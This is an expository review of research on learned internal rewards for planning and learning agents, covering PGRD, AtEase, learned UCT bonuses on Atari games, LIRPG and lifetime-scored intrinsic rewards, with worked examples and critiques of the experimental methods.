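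Sorg and colleagues started these birds' weights at random values between −0.001 and 0.001, because they found that starting with the objective reward led to very poor exploration. A likely reason is that a bird with the wrong model expects to reach the worm by walking through a wall. At τ = 100, a difference of 0.05 in planned value makes the preferred action 148 times as likely as the alternative, so the bird keeps pushing against the wall. Until it eats, r is zero and the weights do not change. With the small random weights, no action is more than 1.22 times as likely as another for a depth-0 bird. Sorg acknowledges in his thesis that PGRD has no systematic way of exploring and describes its exploration as "effectively random".

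The third experiment again used the bird that cannot see the worm from a distance and plans with a misleading model. Without PGRD, birds that planned did worse than birds that did not. With PGRD and the four compact features, return improved at every planning depth, though only slightly at depth 0. The full table has more weights and did better in another world, but it performed poorly here because it has no information about where the bird has already looked.

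The last experiment used Acrobot, a two-link arm, with a perfect model and 13 features. PGRD at depth 6 beat PGRD at depth 0, and both beat agents that kept the objective reward. Planning far enough to find the best action is intractable in Acrobot, so Sorg and colleagues could not compare these results with the optimum.

Each of these results uses the best of many combinations of α and ξ, chosen separately for each depth. PGRD learns a reward within one lifetime, but finding those settings required running the agent for many lifetimes.

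### Whether the search pays for itself

Time spent improving the reward could instead go into deeper planning. Sorg's thesis leaves this comparison to future work, and Bratman and colleagues take it up. They test for strong mitigation by setting a limit B on computing time per decision and comparing two kinds of agent:

max J(agents that also search for a reward, with cost ≤ B) > max J(agents that pursue R^O, with cost ≤ B).

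Each maximum is taken over all settings that fit within the limit, so the agent with the objective reward can use the time it saves to plan more deeply.

In this design, a critic chooses the internal reward, guided by the objective reward R^O, and an actor plans with that reward. PGRD can serve as the critic when the rewards vary continuously. When there is a finite list of rewards, the critic faces a bandit problem, in which it tries options of unknown value and gradually favours the best. One reward can leave the actor in a good or bad position for the next, so the objective reward received straight after a switch is misleading. The AtEase algorithm therefore holds each reward fixed for a while before evaluating it.

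Bratman and colleagues derive a guarantee for this critic from an earlier theorem about AtEase. The guarantee assumes that under any fixed reward, the average objective return comes within ε of its long-run value in a finite settling time. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's objective return is then within ε of what the same actor would get with the best reward on the list. The number of steps this takes is polynomial in the settling time, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

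Unlike PGRD, AtEase cannot get stuck at a local optimum, but it finds only the best reward on the list. The guarantee also compares actors with the same planning depth. Strong mitigation allows the rival actor to plan more deeply, so only experiments can show whether it holds.

The first test was a foraging grid with a little permanent food in each corridor and one valuable item that moves when the agent eats it. AtEase chose among 125 rewards. Below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, agents that searched for a reward did better than agents that planned with the objective reward. With more time per decision, planning deeper with the objective reward was better, and it was optimal at depth 11.

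The next two worlds used UCT, a planner that simulates many runs from the current state and uses the results of earlier runs to choose actions in later ones. The last world, in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, used a similar planner.

| World | Reward search wins, given a model | Reward search wins, learning a model |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging with pits | below about 8 ms | at all settings tested |
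| Foraging with dark rooms | below about 2 ms | at all settings tested |
| Taxi | below about 4 ms | no clear benefit |

The agents that had to learn a model benefited most in the foraging worlds, partly because the learned rewards encouraged exploration, which improved the model faster.

In the taxi world, AtEase performed poorly even when the actor was given a model. The list held 36 rewards, mostly for being at a particular square or having the passenger in a particular place, and no single one was much use for a whole trip. A critic that learned which reward to use in each state did much better, in effect setting the taxi one subgoal after another. But it too did badly when the actor had to learn its model, possibly because the actor kept changing while the critic was learning about it.

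The largest test was on the board game Othello, against a fixed opponent that also used UCT. The critic was a version of PGRD from *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011). This version treats the simulated runs as independent of the reward, which is not quite true for UCT, so its gradient is approximate. The internal reward gave each of the 64 squares a weight for holding a piece. Learning the weights nearly doubled the time per decision at the largest setting, but given equal time, the agent scored better than one with the objective reward on both 6×6 and 8×8 boards. It learned and played against the same opponent for 30,000 games, so some of its advantage may be specific to that opponent.

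The baseline was also weak for a game program. It used only the values of a win, a draw and a loss, whereas programs that can't search to the end of a game usually score the position where they stop with an evaluation function. Sorg and colleagues show that for their planners this is equivalent to a potential-based bonus, which over a simulated run adds up to a constant plus a score for the last position. A general internal reward can also change the value of what happens before that position.

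They compared internal rewards with evaluation functions in a five-by-five maze with eight pits, using UCT with 100 simulated runs. Early runs in the search choose moves badly and fall into pits, which lowers the estimated value of good routes. Internal rewards learned by PGRD brought the agent close to optimal at every planning depth tested. Evaluation functions did less well, and those learned by PGRD worked better with 5-step runs than with 15-step runs. At 5 steps, they even beat the exact value of each state under optimal play, which is the usual ideal for an evaluation function but doesn't account for the planner's errors.

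The advantage was narrower in Othello. In Sorg's thesis, the general reward beat the evaluation functions when the agent looked 16 moves ahead, but not at 2 moves, where there is little search error to correct. At 32 moves, the best reward and the best evaluation function were statistically indistinguishable.

Sorg also trained evaluation functions with SARSA, a standard method of learning values from experience. At 16 and 32 moves, the agents that used them improved at first and then got worse as training continued, while those trained with PGRD improved steadily. He suggests that SARSA reached good weights by chance and then moved away from them, because it optimizes how accurately the values of positions are predicted, regardless of how well this planner plays with those predictions.

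## Learned reward bonuses for tree search in 25 Atari games

In the experiments so far, a designer chose the features of the internal reward by hand, such as the time since the bird last visited a square. Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, replaced these features with a neural network that computes a reward bonus from the screen of a video game. They trained the network with PGRD-DL, an adaptation of PGRD, and tested it on 25 Atari 2600 games. With the learned bonus, the planner scored 39 times as much as without it in one game, twice as much in another and a fifth less in a third.

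### How UCT chooses a move

The planner is UCT, which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. To choose one move, UCT simulates a number of runs from the current state, all up to the same length. Whenever a simulated run reaches a state s at depth d, it continues with the action a that has the highest value of

Q(s, a, d) + c · √( ln n(s, d) / n(s, a, d) ).

Q(s, a, d) is the average discounted reward that earlier runs collected after taking a in state s at depth d. n(s, d) is the number of earlier runs that reached s at depth d, and n(s, a, d) is the number of those that then took a. The second term is large for actions that few runs have tried, so UCT treats every state in the tree as a separate bandit problem. When the runs are finished, the agent compares only the Q-values of the first moves and takes the one with the highest.

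Suppose ten runs have passed through a state. Eight went left and averaged 0.5, and two went right and averaged 0.4. With c = 0.1, the totals are 0.554 for left and 0.507 for right, so the next run goes left. With c = 1, they are 1.04 and 1.47, so the next run goes right.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong first move falls to zero as the number of runs grows. Guo and colleagues' agents are far from that limit. They simulate 100 runs of 100 frames each, and their exploration constant of 0.1 is far smaller than the proof requires. The agent chooses an action on every fourth frame, so a run covers 25 decisions, or 1.7 seconds of play at the console's 60 frames per second. In Q\*Bert, where the agent has five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) possible sequences of 25 decisions.

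UCT uses the game emulator as its model, so its predictions are exact, but the agent is limited by the number and length of its simulated runs. Sorg and colleagues list three errors in UCT that a better reward can offset: it ignores everything after the end of a run, chance events make its averages noisy, and its early runs choose moves badly but still count towards the averages. Chance events matter little here because the emulator is deterministic once a game has started. The other two errors remain, and scarce rewards make them worse. If none of the 100 runs scores a point, every first move has a value of zero and UCT cannot rank them.

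### A bonus computed from the screen

The internal reward is

R^I(s, a) = CNN(s, a; θ) + R^O(s, a),

where R^O is based on the change in the game score and CNN stands for a convolutional neural network with weights θ. A network of this kind moves small filters across an image to detect local patterns, and its later layers combine these into larger ones. Its input here is the last four screens, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. Two layers of filters and a layer of 256 units lead to one output per action, which is the bonus for taking that action on that screen. The layer sizes imply about 680,000 weights, compared with 324 in the full reward table for the foraging grid. Guo and colleagues used the same layers for every game but trained the weights separately for each.

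UCT adds the bonus at every step of every simulated run. The value of an action becomes

Q^I(s, a, d) = average over runs through (s, a, d) of Σ_h γ^(h−d) R^I(s_h, a_h),

where h runs from d to the end of the simulated run and γ is 0.99. The bonus therefore affects the decision twice. It changes the values that the agent compares at the end, and it also changes which actions later runs try. If the network gives a penalty of 0.5 for stepping towards an edge, the runs that take this step average 0.5 less than they otherwise would, and UCT sends more of the remaining runs elsewhere.

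As in the original PGRD, only the objective return determines how good a bonus is, and it excludes bonuses and rewards from simulated runs. Training changes only θ, to increase the expected objective return. The number of runs, their length and the exploration constant stay fixed.

### Why the first version diverged

During training, the agent picks its moves at random with softmax probabilities μ, as in the original PGRD. The gradient has to pass from the chosen move through UCT's averages to the rewards in the simulated runs. For a run that started with action b, the derivative of log μ(a_t) with respect to the reward at depth h is

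(1 − μ(b)) · γ^h / n(b) if b is the chosen action a_t, and −μ(b) · γ^h / n(b) otherwise,

where n(b) is the number of runs that started with b. Suppose 60 runs started with left and 40 with right, and the agent goes left, which had a probability of 0.7. The first reward in each left run then gets a weight of 0.3/60 = 0.005, and the first reward in each right run gets −0.3/40 = −0.0075. If points follow, the update raises the bonuses for whatever the left runs met and lowers them for whatever the right runs met.

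Like the version of PGRD for Othello, this formula ignores how the bonus affects which runs UCT simulates. Sorg and colleagues justify this by noting that the effect disappears as the number of runs goes to infinity, but it may still matter with 100 runs.

When Guo and colleagues first trained the network with the original PGRD, its weights could diverge and performance collapsed. They attribute this to the large variance of the gradient estimate but publish no data from these attempts. The estimate is noisy partly because PGRD multiplies each objective reward by a decaying sum of gradients from recent moves. With their decay factor of 0.99, about 100 moves contribute to this sum, many of which had nothing to do with the reward.

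The size of the rewards also adds noise. For example, an agent might have two equally likely actions that earn 11 and 10, and a single weight that adds a bonus to the first. When the agent takes the first action, the weight moves by 11 × 0.5 = 5.5 times the step size. When it takes the second, the weight moves by 10 × (−0.5) = −5 times the step size. The average, 0.25, is the correct gradient. But if the agent happens to take the second action six times in ten, the weight moves by a total of −8 times the step size instead of +2.5.

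PGRD-DL uses a remedy from Weaver and Tao (2001), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which is to subtract the average reward b from each reward. In the example b is 10.5, and the two updates become 0.5 × 0.5 and (−0.5) × (−0.5). Both equal 0.25, so the noise is gone and the average is unchanged. The average never changes in a problem like this, because the subtracted part has the expected value

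b · Σ_a μ(a) · ∇μ(a)/μ(a) = b · ∇ Σ_a μ(a) = b · ∇1 = 0.

When actions have delayed effects, the average reward isn't always the best constant to subtract, but Weaver and Tao prove that it becomes the best one as the fading factor approaches 1. In their test on a three-state problem, the best constant was about 0.6 times the average reward with a fading factor of 0.4, and very close to the average with 0.99. At 0.99, the fading factor Guo and colleagues use, the estimates were also much worse without subtracting a baseline.

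A network is probably more vulnerable to this noise than a table of rewards, because one bad update can change the bonus on every screen rather than in a single situation. That can also change the behaviour that produces the data for the next update. PGRD-DL also changes the weights only at the end of an episode, and it uses ADAM, a standard method that adjusts the step size for each weight according to that weight's recent gradients. Without results for the diverging version, it's hard to say how much each of these choices helped.

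### Scores with and without the bonus

Guo and colleagues left out games in which UCT already achieves the highest possible score, such as Pong and Boxing. For each of the 25 games, they trained a bonus for 5,000 games or a million steps, whichever came first. They then fixed the weights and had the agent play 20 evaluation games, always choosing the move with the highest value. For comparison, UCT played using the objective reward, with the same number and length of runs.

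They also gave UCT with the objective reward more time. Computing the bonuses raises the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds, and a planner could use the extra time for more simulation. The "deeper" search uses runs of 200 frames instead of 100, and the "wider" search uses 200 runs instead of 100. Both take slightly longer per decision than the search with the bonus.

The table gives mean scores for eight of the 25 games, with standard errors over the evaluation games in brackets. The last two columns give the ratios of the score with the bonus to the original search's score and to the score of the better of the two larger searches.

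| Game | Objective reward | Learned bonus | Deeper | Wider | Ratio to original | Ratio to larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 (1,507) | 826,785 (3,865) | 33,000 (4,428) | 22,755 (1,294) | 39.28 | 25.05 |
| DemonAttack | 5,696 (3,316) | 121,472 (201) | 72,968 (13,590) | 67,166 (11,604) | 21.32 | 1.66 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 (409) | 47,599 (2,407) | 6,444 (1,020) | 4,456 (688) | 17.59 | 7.39 |
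| Asterix | 11,700 (3,938) | 60,353 (19,902) | 99,728 (16) | 77,211 (10,377) | 5.16 | 0.61 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4,928 (513) | 10,312 (781) | 6,259 (927) | 4,967 (606) | 2.09 | 1.65 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 (114) | 1,824 (88) | 2,154 (142) | 1,516 (166) | 1.23 | 0.85 |
| BeamRider | 2,907 (322) | 2,794 (232) | 2,940 (537) | 2,526 (333) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| UpNDown | 127,515 (10,628) | 103,351 (5,802) | 109,083 (9,949) | 144,410 (38,760) | 0.81 | 0.72 |

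Guo and colleagues report significant improvements over the original search in 18 of the 25 games, but do not name the statistical test. The score rose more than tenfold in four games, between two- and tenfold in seven, and by 20 to 81 per cent in the other seven. The median ratio over all 25 games is 1.66, so StarGunner is far from typical. The seven games without a significant gain are Assault, BankHeist, BeamRider, Berzerk, Centipede, UpNDown and VideoPinball, with ratios from 0.81 to 1.10.

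In UpNDown, the bonus may have hurt performance. The score was about 24,000 lower with the bonus, which is two standard errors of the difference. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one in 25 comparisons, so the evidence is weak. But nothing in the method rules out a loss, because PGRD-DL returns the final weights from training without comparing them to a bonus of zero.

The average score can also hide a lot of variation between plays of the same game. In Asterix, the standard error with the bonus implies a standard deviation of about 89,000 points, which is more than the mean. A few very high-scoring plays must account for much of the fivefold improvement.

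### Comparison with larger searches

The bonus brought a significant gain in 18 games, and it beat the better of the two larger searches in all of them except Asterix, Robotank and Space Invaders. In two of those 15 games, BattleZone and Phoenix, the lead was less than two standard errors. In the seven games without a significant gain, at least one of the larger searches had a higher mean than the search with the bonus. Going by the means, more simulation was therefore the better use of the extra time in 10 of the 25 games. Comparing the bonus with the better of two noisy results slightly favours the larger searches, so the count of 15 is, if anything, slightly low.

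This comparison includes the time needed to compute the bonus during play but not the time needed to learn it. At 0.3 seconds per decision, a million training steps take about three and a half days. The result therefore falls short of strong mitigation, which requires also counting the time needed to find the reward.

Results from a much larger search give some idea of how far the small one fell short of what UCT can achieve. In *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play*, Guo, Singh and colleagues had earlier used UCT with 10,000 runs per decision and a depth of 300, at least 300 times as much simulation as in the small search. They list its scores alongside those of Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learns Q-values with a convolutional network and plays without planning. Five games appear in both papers.

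| Game | UCT, 100 runs | UCT, 100 runs, with bonus | UCT, 10,000 runs | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 2,907 | 2,794 | 7,233 | 4,092 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 406 | 168 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 18,850 | 1,952 |
| Seaquest | 422 | 2,023 | 3,257 | 1,705 |
| Space Invaders | 1,488 | 1,824 | 2,354 | 581 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the larger search used a higher exploration constant and planned with the unmodified game score. Even so, in Breakout and Q\*Bert the learned bonus raised the score more than a several-hundredfold increase in simulation did. In BeamRider, the bonus didn't help, although the larger search scored two and a half times as much as the small one, which shows that the small search had plenty of room to improve. In three of the five games, DQN scored higher than the small search did with the objective reward. Some of the large ratios are therefore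 relative to a weak baseline, as they were for the foraging birds.

### Bonuses for avoiding delayed harm

Guo and colleagues watched some of the games and looked up the bonuses at particular moments. In one Ms. Pacman position, the agent will run into an enemy if it keeps moving up. The network gives a negative bonus for staying on course and positive bonuses for the moves that lead away. The objective reward is zero for all of these moves. In a Q\*Bert position, moving left would take the agent off the edge of the pyramid. It would then fall for many steps before losing a life, with an objective reward of zero throughout the fall. The network gives a negative bonus for moving left and positive bonuses for the other actions.

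The objective reward has no penalty for dying. A simulated run that ends in a lost life stops collecting points, so if no points were within reach, UCT rates dying and surviving equally. The training can link a move to much later consequences than the search can, because the fading total still contains 37 per cent of a move's original contribution after 100 decisions, whereas a simulated run covers only 25. If moves towards enemies tend to precede long stretches without points, the training can lower the bonus for those moves, and simulated runs then include the penalty within their 25 decisions.

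A constant bonus of 0.01 per step, regardless of the screen, might achieve some of the same effect. A run that survives for all 25 decisions would collect a discounted total of about 0.22, and a run that ends after five would collect 0.05. UCT would therefore favor survival even though the bonus carried no information about enemies or edges. The learned bonuses are more specific. In Guo and colleagues' plot of the bonuses for all five actions over one game of Q\*Bert, the action with the highest bonus changes many times.

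These examples make it plausible that delayed harm explains part of the improvement in the two games, but Guo and colleagues picked them by inspection and did not measure how much of the score depends on such cases. A comparison with UCT plus a fixed penalty for losing a life would show how much the network adds to a simple hand-written rule. It would also help to test an agent that takes the action with the highest bonus without searching. Because the network has one output per action and learns by policy gradient, it could in principle learn to play with little help from UCT.

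Delayed harm may also explain the uneven results, since a bonus of this kind should help most in games where mistakes take longer than 1.7 seconds to show. The paper does not test this by measuring delays in the 25 games. Doubling the length of the runs raised the score more than tenfold in Breakout and DemonAttack, which fits the idea that the original search was too short. But doubling the number of runs helped almost as much in DemonAttack, and in StarGunner the bonus helped far more than either change.

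### Training for one score and reporting another

Part of the unevenness may come from using different rewards in training and evaluation. For training, Guo and colleagues set the objective reward to +1 for every increase in the game score and −1 for every decrease, which keeps the rewards on the same scale in all games. The evaluation used the original score. An agent that collects twenty items worth 10 points each earns 20 in training and 200 in evaluation, while one that collects five items worth 100 points each earns 5 in training and 500 in evaluation. In a game with items of very different values, training can therefore improve the objective return and lower the score in the table.

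UCT also planned with the cut rewards, both with and without the bonus, so this handicap affects the baseline too. But only the agent with the bonus had a network that was trained for up to a million steps on the wrong relative values of items.

Episodes also ended sooner in training, when the agent lost one life, than in evaluation, when it had lost them all. An agent with lives to spare may benefit from giving one up for a large number of points, but training gives it no reason to, because nothing after the lost life counts towards the episode.

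The baseline causes another discrepancy, which follows from the paper's formulas although the paper does not discuss it. Weaver and Tao's proof applies to tasks that go on forever, where subtracting b at every step affects all policies equally. In a game that can end early, the total subtracted grows the longer the agent survives. If b is 0.1, an agent that earns 10 in 100 steps is left with 10 − 10 = 0, while an agent that earns 15 in 200 steps is left with 15 − 20 = −5, despite its higher objective return. The update as described therefore favours a high reward per step over a high total, at least over the hundred or so steps that the fading total covers. This could discourage slow, careful play in games where survival matters most.

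The agent also chose its moves by softmax in training but always took the best one in evaluation. The best internal reward depends on how often an agent acts at random, as Fish-or-Bait showed. An agent that sometimes makes random moves should keep well away from the edge of the pyramid, but a bonus that teaches it to do so may make the evaluation agent too cautious, since that agent can safely use the outer squares. Removing the randomness probably still raises the score in most games, because it also removes accidental mistakes.

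Guo and colleagues tried four learning rates on Ms. Pacman and Q\*Bert and chose 10⁻⁴, which gave the largest total improvement. Both games did well in the final results, which is less surprising because the learning rate was chosen for them. The bonus still brought significant gains in 16 of the other 23 games, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the two games used for tuning. But 10⁻⁴ may be a poor learning rate for some of those 23, and tuning it separately for each game might have produced gains in a few of the games where the bonus failed.

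The limit of a million steps also affects games unequally, because PGRD-DL updates the network once per episode. A million steps allow 5,000 updates if episodes last 200 steps, but only 500 if they last 2,000. Updates therefore become less frequent as an agent gets better at staying alive.

The paper does not show which of these explanations applies to which game, because Guo and colleagues did not vary the cut rewards, the episode endings or the learning rate separately. They also report only one learned bonus per game. The standard errors measure only how much the score varies when the same network plays 20 games, so a second network trained from different random weights might score quite differently. The gains are uneven across the 25 games, but the paper does not measure how much they would vary if training were repeated on the same game. The fall in UpNDown and the smaller gains, such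 as the 20 per cent in Phoenix, are the results most likely to change.

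## Learned internal rewards in agents that are themselves learning

A planner such as UCT plans each decision from scratch, so a change in the bonus can change its next move. An agent that learns a policy acts on that policy, and the bonus affects its behavior only when an update uses it to change the policy's parameters. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for stepping away from an enemy becomes more likely to do so in later games. The designer can tell how much the bonus helped only from the objective rewards that arrive after the update.

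In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh therefore pass the gradient through the policy update, whereas PGRD passes it through a planner. They call their algorithm LIRPG, for Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient.

### The gradient through a policy update

The agent's policy π_θ gives a probability for each action, and θ now stands for the policy's parameters. A separate network with parameters η computes the bonus, so that

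R^I(s, a) = R^O(s, a) + w · b_η(s, a),

where w is a fixed weight. After an episode, the agent makes an ordinary policy gradient update towards more internal return:

θ′ = θ + α · G^I_t · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

Here α is the step size and G^I_t is the discounted internal return from step t onwards. LIRPG then changes η to increase J^O(θ′), the expected objective return of the updated policy. The bonus affects that return only through θ′, so the chain rule gives

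∇_η J^O(θ′) = ∇_θ′ J^O(θ′) · ∇_η θ′.

The factor ∇_θ′ J^O(θ′) is a standard policy gradient for the objective return. The other factor describes how a different bonus would have changed the update. Since G^I_t is a discounted sum that includes the bonuses, it works out as

∇_η θ′ = α · w · Σ_{i≥t} γ^(i−t) ∇_η b_η(s_i, a_i) · ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t).

The update to η enlarges the bonus if a larger bonus would have moved the policy toward higher objective return, and shrinks it if a larger bonus would have moved the policy toward lower objective return.

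Consider again a one-step task with two actions that earn objective rewards of 1 and 0. Let b₁ and b₂ be their bonuses, with w = 1, and let the policy take the good action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Averaged over the agent's choices, the policy update is

θ′ = θ + α · p(1 − p) · (1 + b₁ − b₂).

With α = 1, θ = 0 and no bonuses yet, θ′ is 0.25 and the probability of the good action rises from 0.5 to p′ = 0.562. The derivative of p′ with respect to b₁ is p′(1 − p′) · p(1 − p) = 0.246 × 0.25 ≈ 0.062. With a step size of 1 for the bonuses, b₁ rises by 0.062 and b₂ falls by the same amount. The bonuses first affect the second policy update, which raises the probability to 0.629, compared with 0.622 without them.

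In this task, the bonuses only multiply the step size by 1 + b₁ − b₂, so a larger α would have had the same effect. In longer tasks, a bonus can do more because it can reward some steps and not others.

In a task like this, PGRD's bonus keeps growing indefinitely, while LIRPG's levels off. Each change in LIRPG's bonus is proportional to both p(1 − p) and p′(1 − p′), which shrink towards zero as the policy settles on the good action. If the policy's steps are tiny and the bonus step size is 1, the gap b₁ − b₂ ends at √(1 + 4(1 − p₀)) − 1, where p₀ is the initial probability of the good action. That is 0.73 for p₀ = 0.5 and 1.14 for p₀ = 0.1. The same task therefore produces a larger final gap when the policy starts out less likely to choose the good action.

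### Results in Atari games and simulated robots

Zheng, Oh and Singh first added LIRPG to A2C, a policy gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future return and reduce noise. They compared it with plain A2C on 15 Atari games, with five runs of 50 million steps per game. The average score was higher with the learned bonus in all 15 games, and by more than ten per cent in nine.

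The agent with the learned bonus was tuned more than the baseline. Both used A2C's default settings, but the learned bonus has two further settings. Zheng, Oh and Singh tried six values of one and four of the other, and reported the best result for each game. If the bonus made no difference, the baseline's average on each game would be one of 25 similar averages, and the best of the other 24 would beat it with probability 24/25. If the averages were independent, the agent with the bonus would win all 15 games with probability (24/25)¹⁵, or about 54 per cent. Its 15 wins are therefore weak evidence that the bonus helps. The nine larger gains are stronger evidence, although picking the best of 24 combinations inflates them too.

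Zheng, Oh and Singh also tested a constant bonus for every step the agent survives, a comparison missing from Guo and colleagues' tree-search experiments. The learned bonus did better in 13 of the 15 games, all except Space Invaders and Asterix. The tuning was again unequal, because they chose the constant, 0.01, on two games and used it for all 15. However, when they froze the networks from a good run of each game and let the agent keep playing, the learned bonus for most actions varied with the situation, unlike a constant bonus.

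The evidence from simulated robots is better in this respect, because the bonus settings were the same for every task. The five tasks come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and reward robots such as Hopper and Humanoid for moving forward. To make learning harder, Zheng, Oh and Singh gave the agent the summed objective reward only every 20 steps. The agent learned with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Over ten runs of a million steps, the learned bonus significantly improved performance in four tasks and worsened it in the fifth, which uses a four-legged robot called Ant.

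In a further test, the policy learned from the network's output alone, without the objective reward. It did about as well as a policy trained on both rewards in three tasks, worse in Hopper and better in HalfCheetah. The objective reward still influenced the policy indirectly, because the network was trained on it. The results may have been similar partly because the agent with both rewards received little objective reward. Zheng, Oh and Singh had multiplied it by 0.01, while the learned bonus could be as large as 1 at every step. Even so, the policies learned to move forward, which a constant bonus for survival could not have taught them. No new agent was trained with a finished reward in these experiments, so they do not show whether the reward would help a policy that had not developed alongside it.

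### Why the gains are uneven

Zheng, Oh and Singh do not establish when the method helps and when it does not. Its derivation suggests several reasons why it might not help, but their experiments do not distinguish between them.

LIRPG evaluates a bonus by its effect on the objective return after one update. Suppose a corridor has a reward of 10 at the far end and each step forward costs 0.1. Until the agent reaches the end, its episodes contain only the costs, so LIRPG lowers any bonus for moving forward, even though fifty updates with that bonus might have taught the agent to reach the reward.

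Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, measured how much such short-sightedness worsens the final loss when a program tunes learning rates. Their test problem is a bowl-shaped loss function in 1,000 dimensions, steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with random errors in every gradient. At a high learning rate, the errors make the parameters bounce around in the steep directions. Lowering the rate reduces the loss at once but slows progress in the flat directions, where most of the remaining gains are. After 250 steps, the expected loss was 63.86 with a schedule optimised for each next step, 42.19 with the best fixed setting, and 4.25 with a schedule optimised for the final loss.

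The bias appeared only when the problem had both noise and unequal steepness. Wu and colleagues also found it when training a small network to recognise handwritten digits. After 20,000 steps, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with a schedule tuned for 100 steps as with one tuned for the full 20,000.

They did not study rewards, so applying their result to LIRPG is an inference. The inference is most direct where the bonus acts as a step size, as in the two-action task. Policy gradients also meet one of the two conditions for the bias, because they are noisy.

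Another problem comes from reusing data. The gradient of J^O(θ′) calls for an episode played with the updated policy. To avoid playing a second episode, LIRPG uses the old one again and replaces that gradient with

G^O_t · ∇_θ′ π_θ′(a_t | s_t) / π_θ(a_t | s_t).

Importance sampling corrects for the change of policy by dividing by the old probability. This correction assumes that θ′ does not depend on the episode, but here θ′ results from the episode.

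Suppose two actions earn rewards of 2 and 1, and the policy takes the better one 90 per cent of the time. If the agent uses one episode to update the policy and a fresh one to evaluate it, the average gradient is 0.0081α for the better action's bonus and −0.0081α for the other's, when α is small. If it uses one episode for both, the gradients are 0.018α and 0.081α, so the worse action's bonus grows four and a half times as fast as the better one's. This happens because each episode contains only one action. The update makes that action more likely, and the same positive return is then counted as evidence that the update was an improvement.

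The error is smaller in practice. Each A2C update combines 80 steps from 16 parallel games, so most of the evidence about a step comes from other steps. The critic also reduces the error, because the agent compares each return with an expected value. Wu and colleagues saw a related problem when they used a single batch of data for a whole five-step look-ahead. The tuned learning rates became very large and training became unstable.

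Later methods often use separate data. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of agents that learn reusable skills, describes a method that updates the rewards for those skills using a new trajectory from the updated policies. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a coefficient in the same way as LIRPG trains its bonus, but scores the updated policy on a different batch of data.

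The reward also changes while the policy is learning from it. The critic predicts future internal return, and every change in η makes its predictions slightly out of date. In the Atari runs, Zheng, Oh and Singh gradually reduced the step size for η to zero, so the reward eventually stopped changing. In the MuJoCo runs they kept the step size constant, which may have contributed to the failure in Ant, although the other four tasks improved with the same setting.

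Letting the policy finish learning before evaluating the reward avoids both the short look-ahead and the moving reward. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) takes the gradient at the policy that is optimal for the current reward. However, this loses most of the benefit of a bonus, since only bounded agents gain from one.

### Scoring a reward over a whole lifetime

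In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) call LIRPG's objective myopic and return to the original optimal reward problem, in which an internal reward is scored over an agent's whole lifetime. Each lifetime starts with a random policy and a newly drawn task, and lasts many episodes. The policy learns only from the internal reward, whose parameters η are trained to increase the objective return over the lifetime.

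The Random ABC task shows why it matters whether a learned reward is scored over single episodes or over the agent's whole lifetime. A small room contains three objects, and an episode ends when the agent touches one. For each lifetime of 50 episodes, the program draws a value for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. In a single episode C is the best choice, worth 0.25 on average, while A is worth 0. Always choosing C earns 12.5 on average over the lifetime. An agent that tries A, then C, and then keeps to the better one earns 0 + 0.25 + 48 × 0.396 ≈ 19.3. Trying A first lowers the average reward in that episode by 0.25 but raises the lifetime total by almost 7, and a score based on single episodes misses this later gain.

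A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many for the gradient to pass through. Zheng and colleagues cut it off after five updates and estimate the rest of the lifetime return as

G^life_t ≈ r_{t+1} + γr_{t+2} + … + γ^(n−1) r_{t+n} + γ^n V_φ(history up to t + n).

Here r is the objective reward, and V_φ is a lifetime value function, a network that estimates how much objective reward the agent will collect over the rest of its life. This network and the reward network are recurrent and carry memory across steps and episodes. The internal reward can therefore depend on what the agent has already tried, even though the policy has no memory of earlier episodes.

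In Random ABC, the learned reward first encouraged the agent to visit both A and C, then to keep visiting the better one, and the results were near-optimal. In another task, the agent must pick up a key before it can open a box. Agents trained on the objective reward never learned to open a box, but agents trained on the learned reward came close to the optimum. In a third task, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward began to penalise whichever of the two the agent currently favoured, which made the policy more random and helped it adapt.

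When Zheng and colleagues replaced the lifetime score with the score of a single episode, results got worse in three of four tasks. The exception was a task where the agent searches several rooms for a hidden goal. There, an exploring agent can find the goal and collect its reward within the same episode. Removing the reward network's memory hurt performance in all four tasks.

This method removes two of LIRPG's problems. It evaluates each updated policy on the next stretch of experience, and it gives new agents a finished reward that no longer changes. It only reduces the short-horizon problem, because the gradient still covers just five updates. The score also falls short of a full lifetime return because it discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.99 per step, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for almost nothing. A hundred steps cover at least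 ten episodes in Random ABC but can be a single episode in the task with the key.

Finding the learned reward takes a lot of experience. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times. In Random ABC, that comes to about 256 million steps, or more than half a million lifetimes of at most 500 steps each. The agents with the objective reward had no such preparation, so the comparison shows what a finished reward can do for a new agent but doesn't count the steps needed to find that reward. All four tasks are also small grid worlds.

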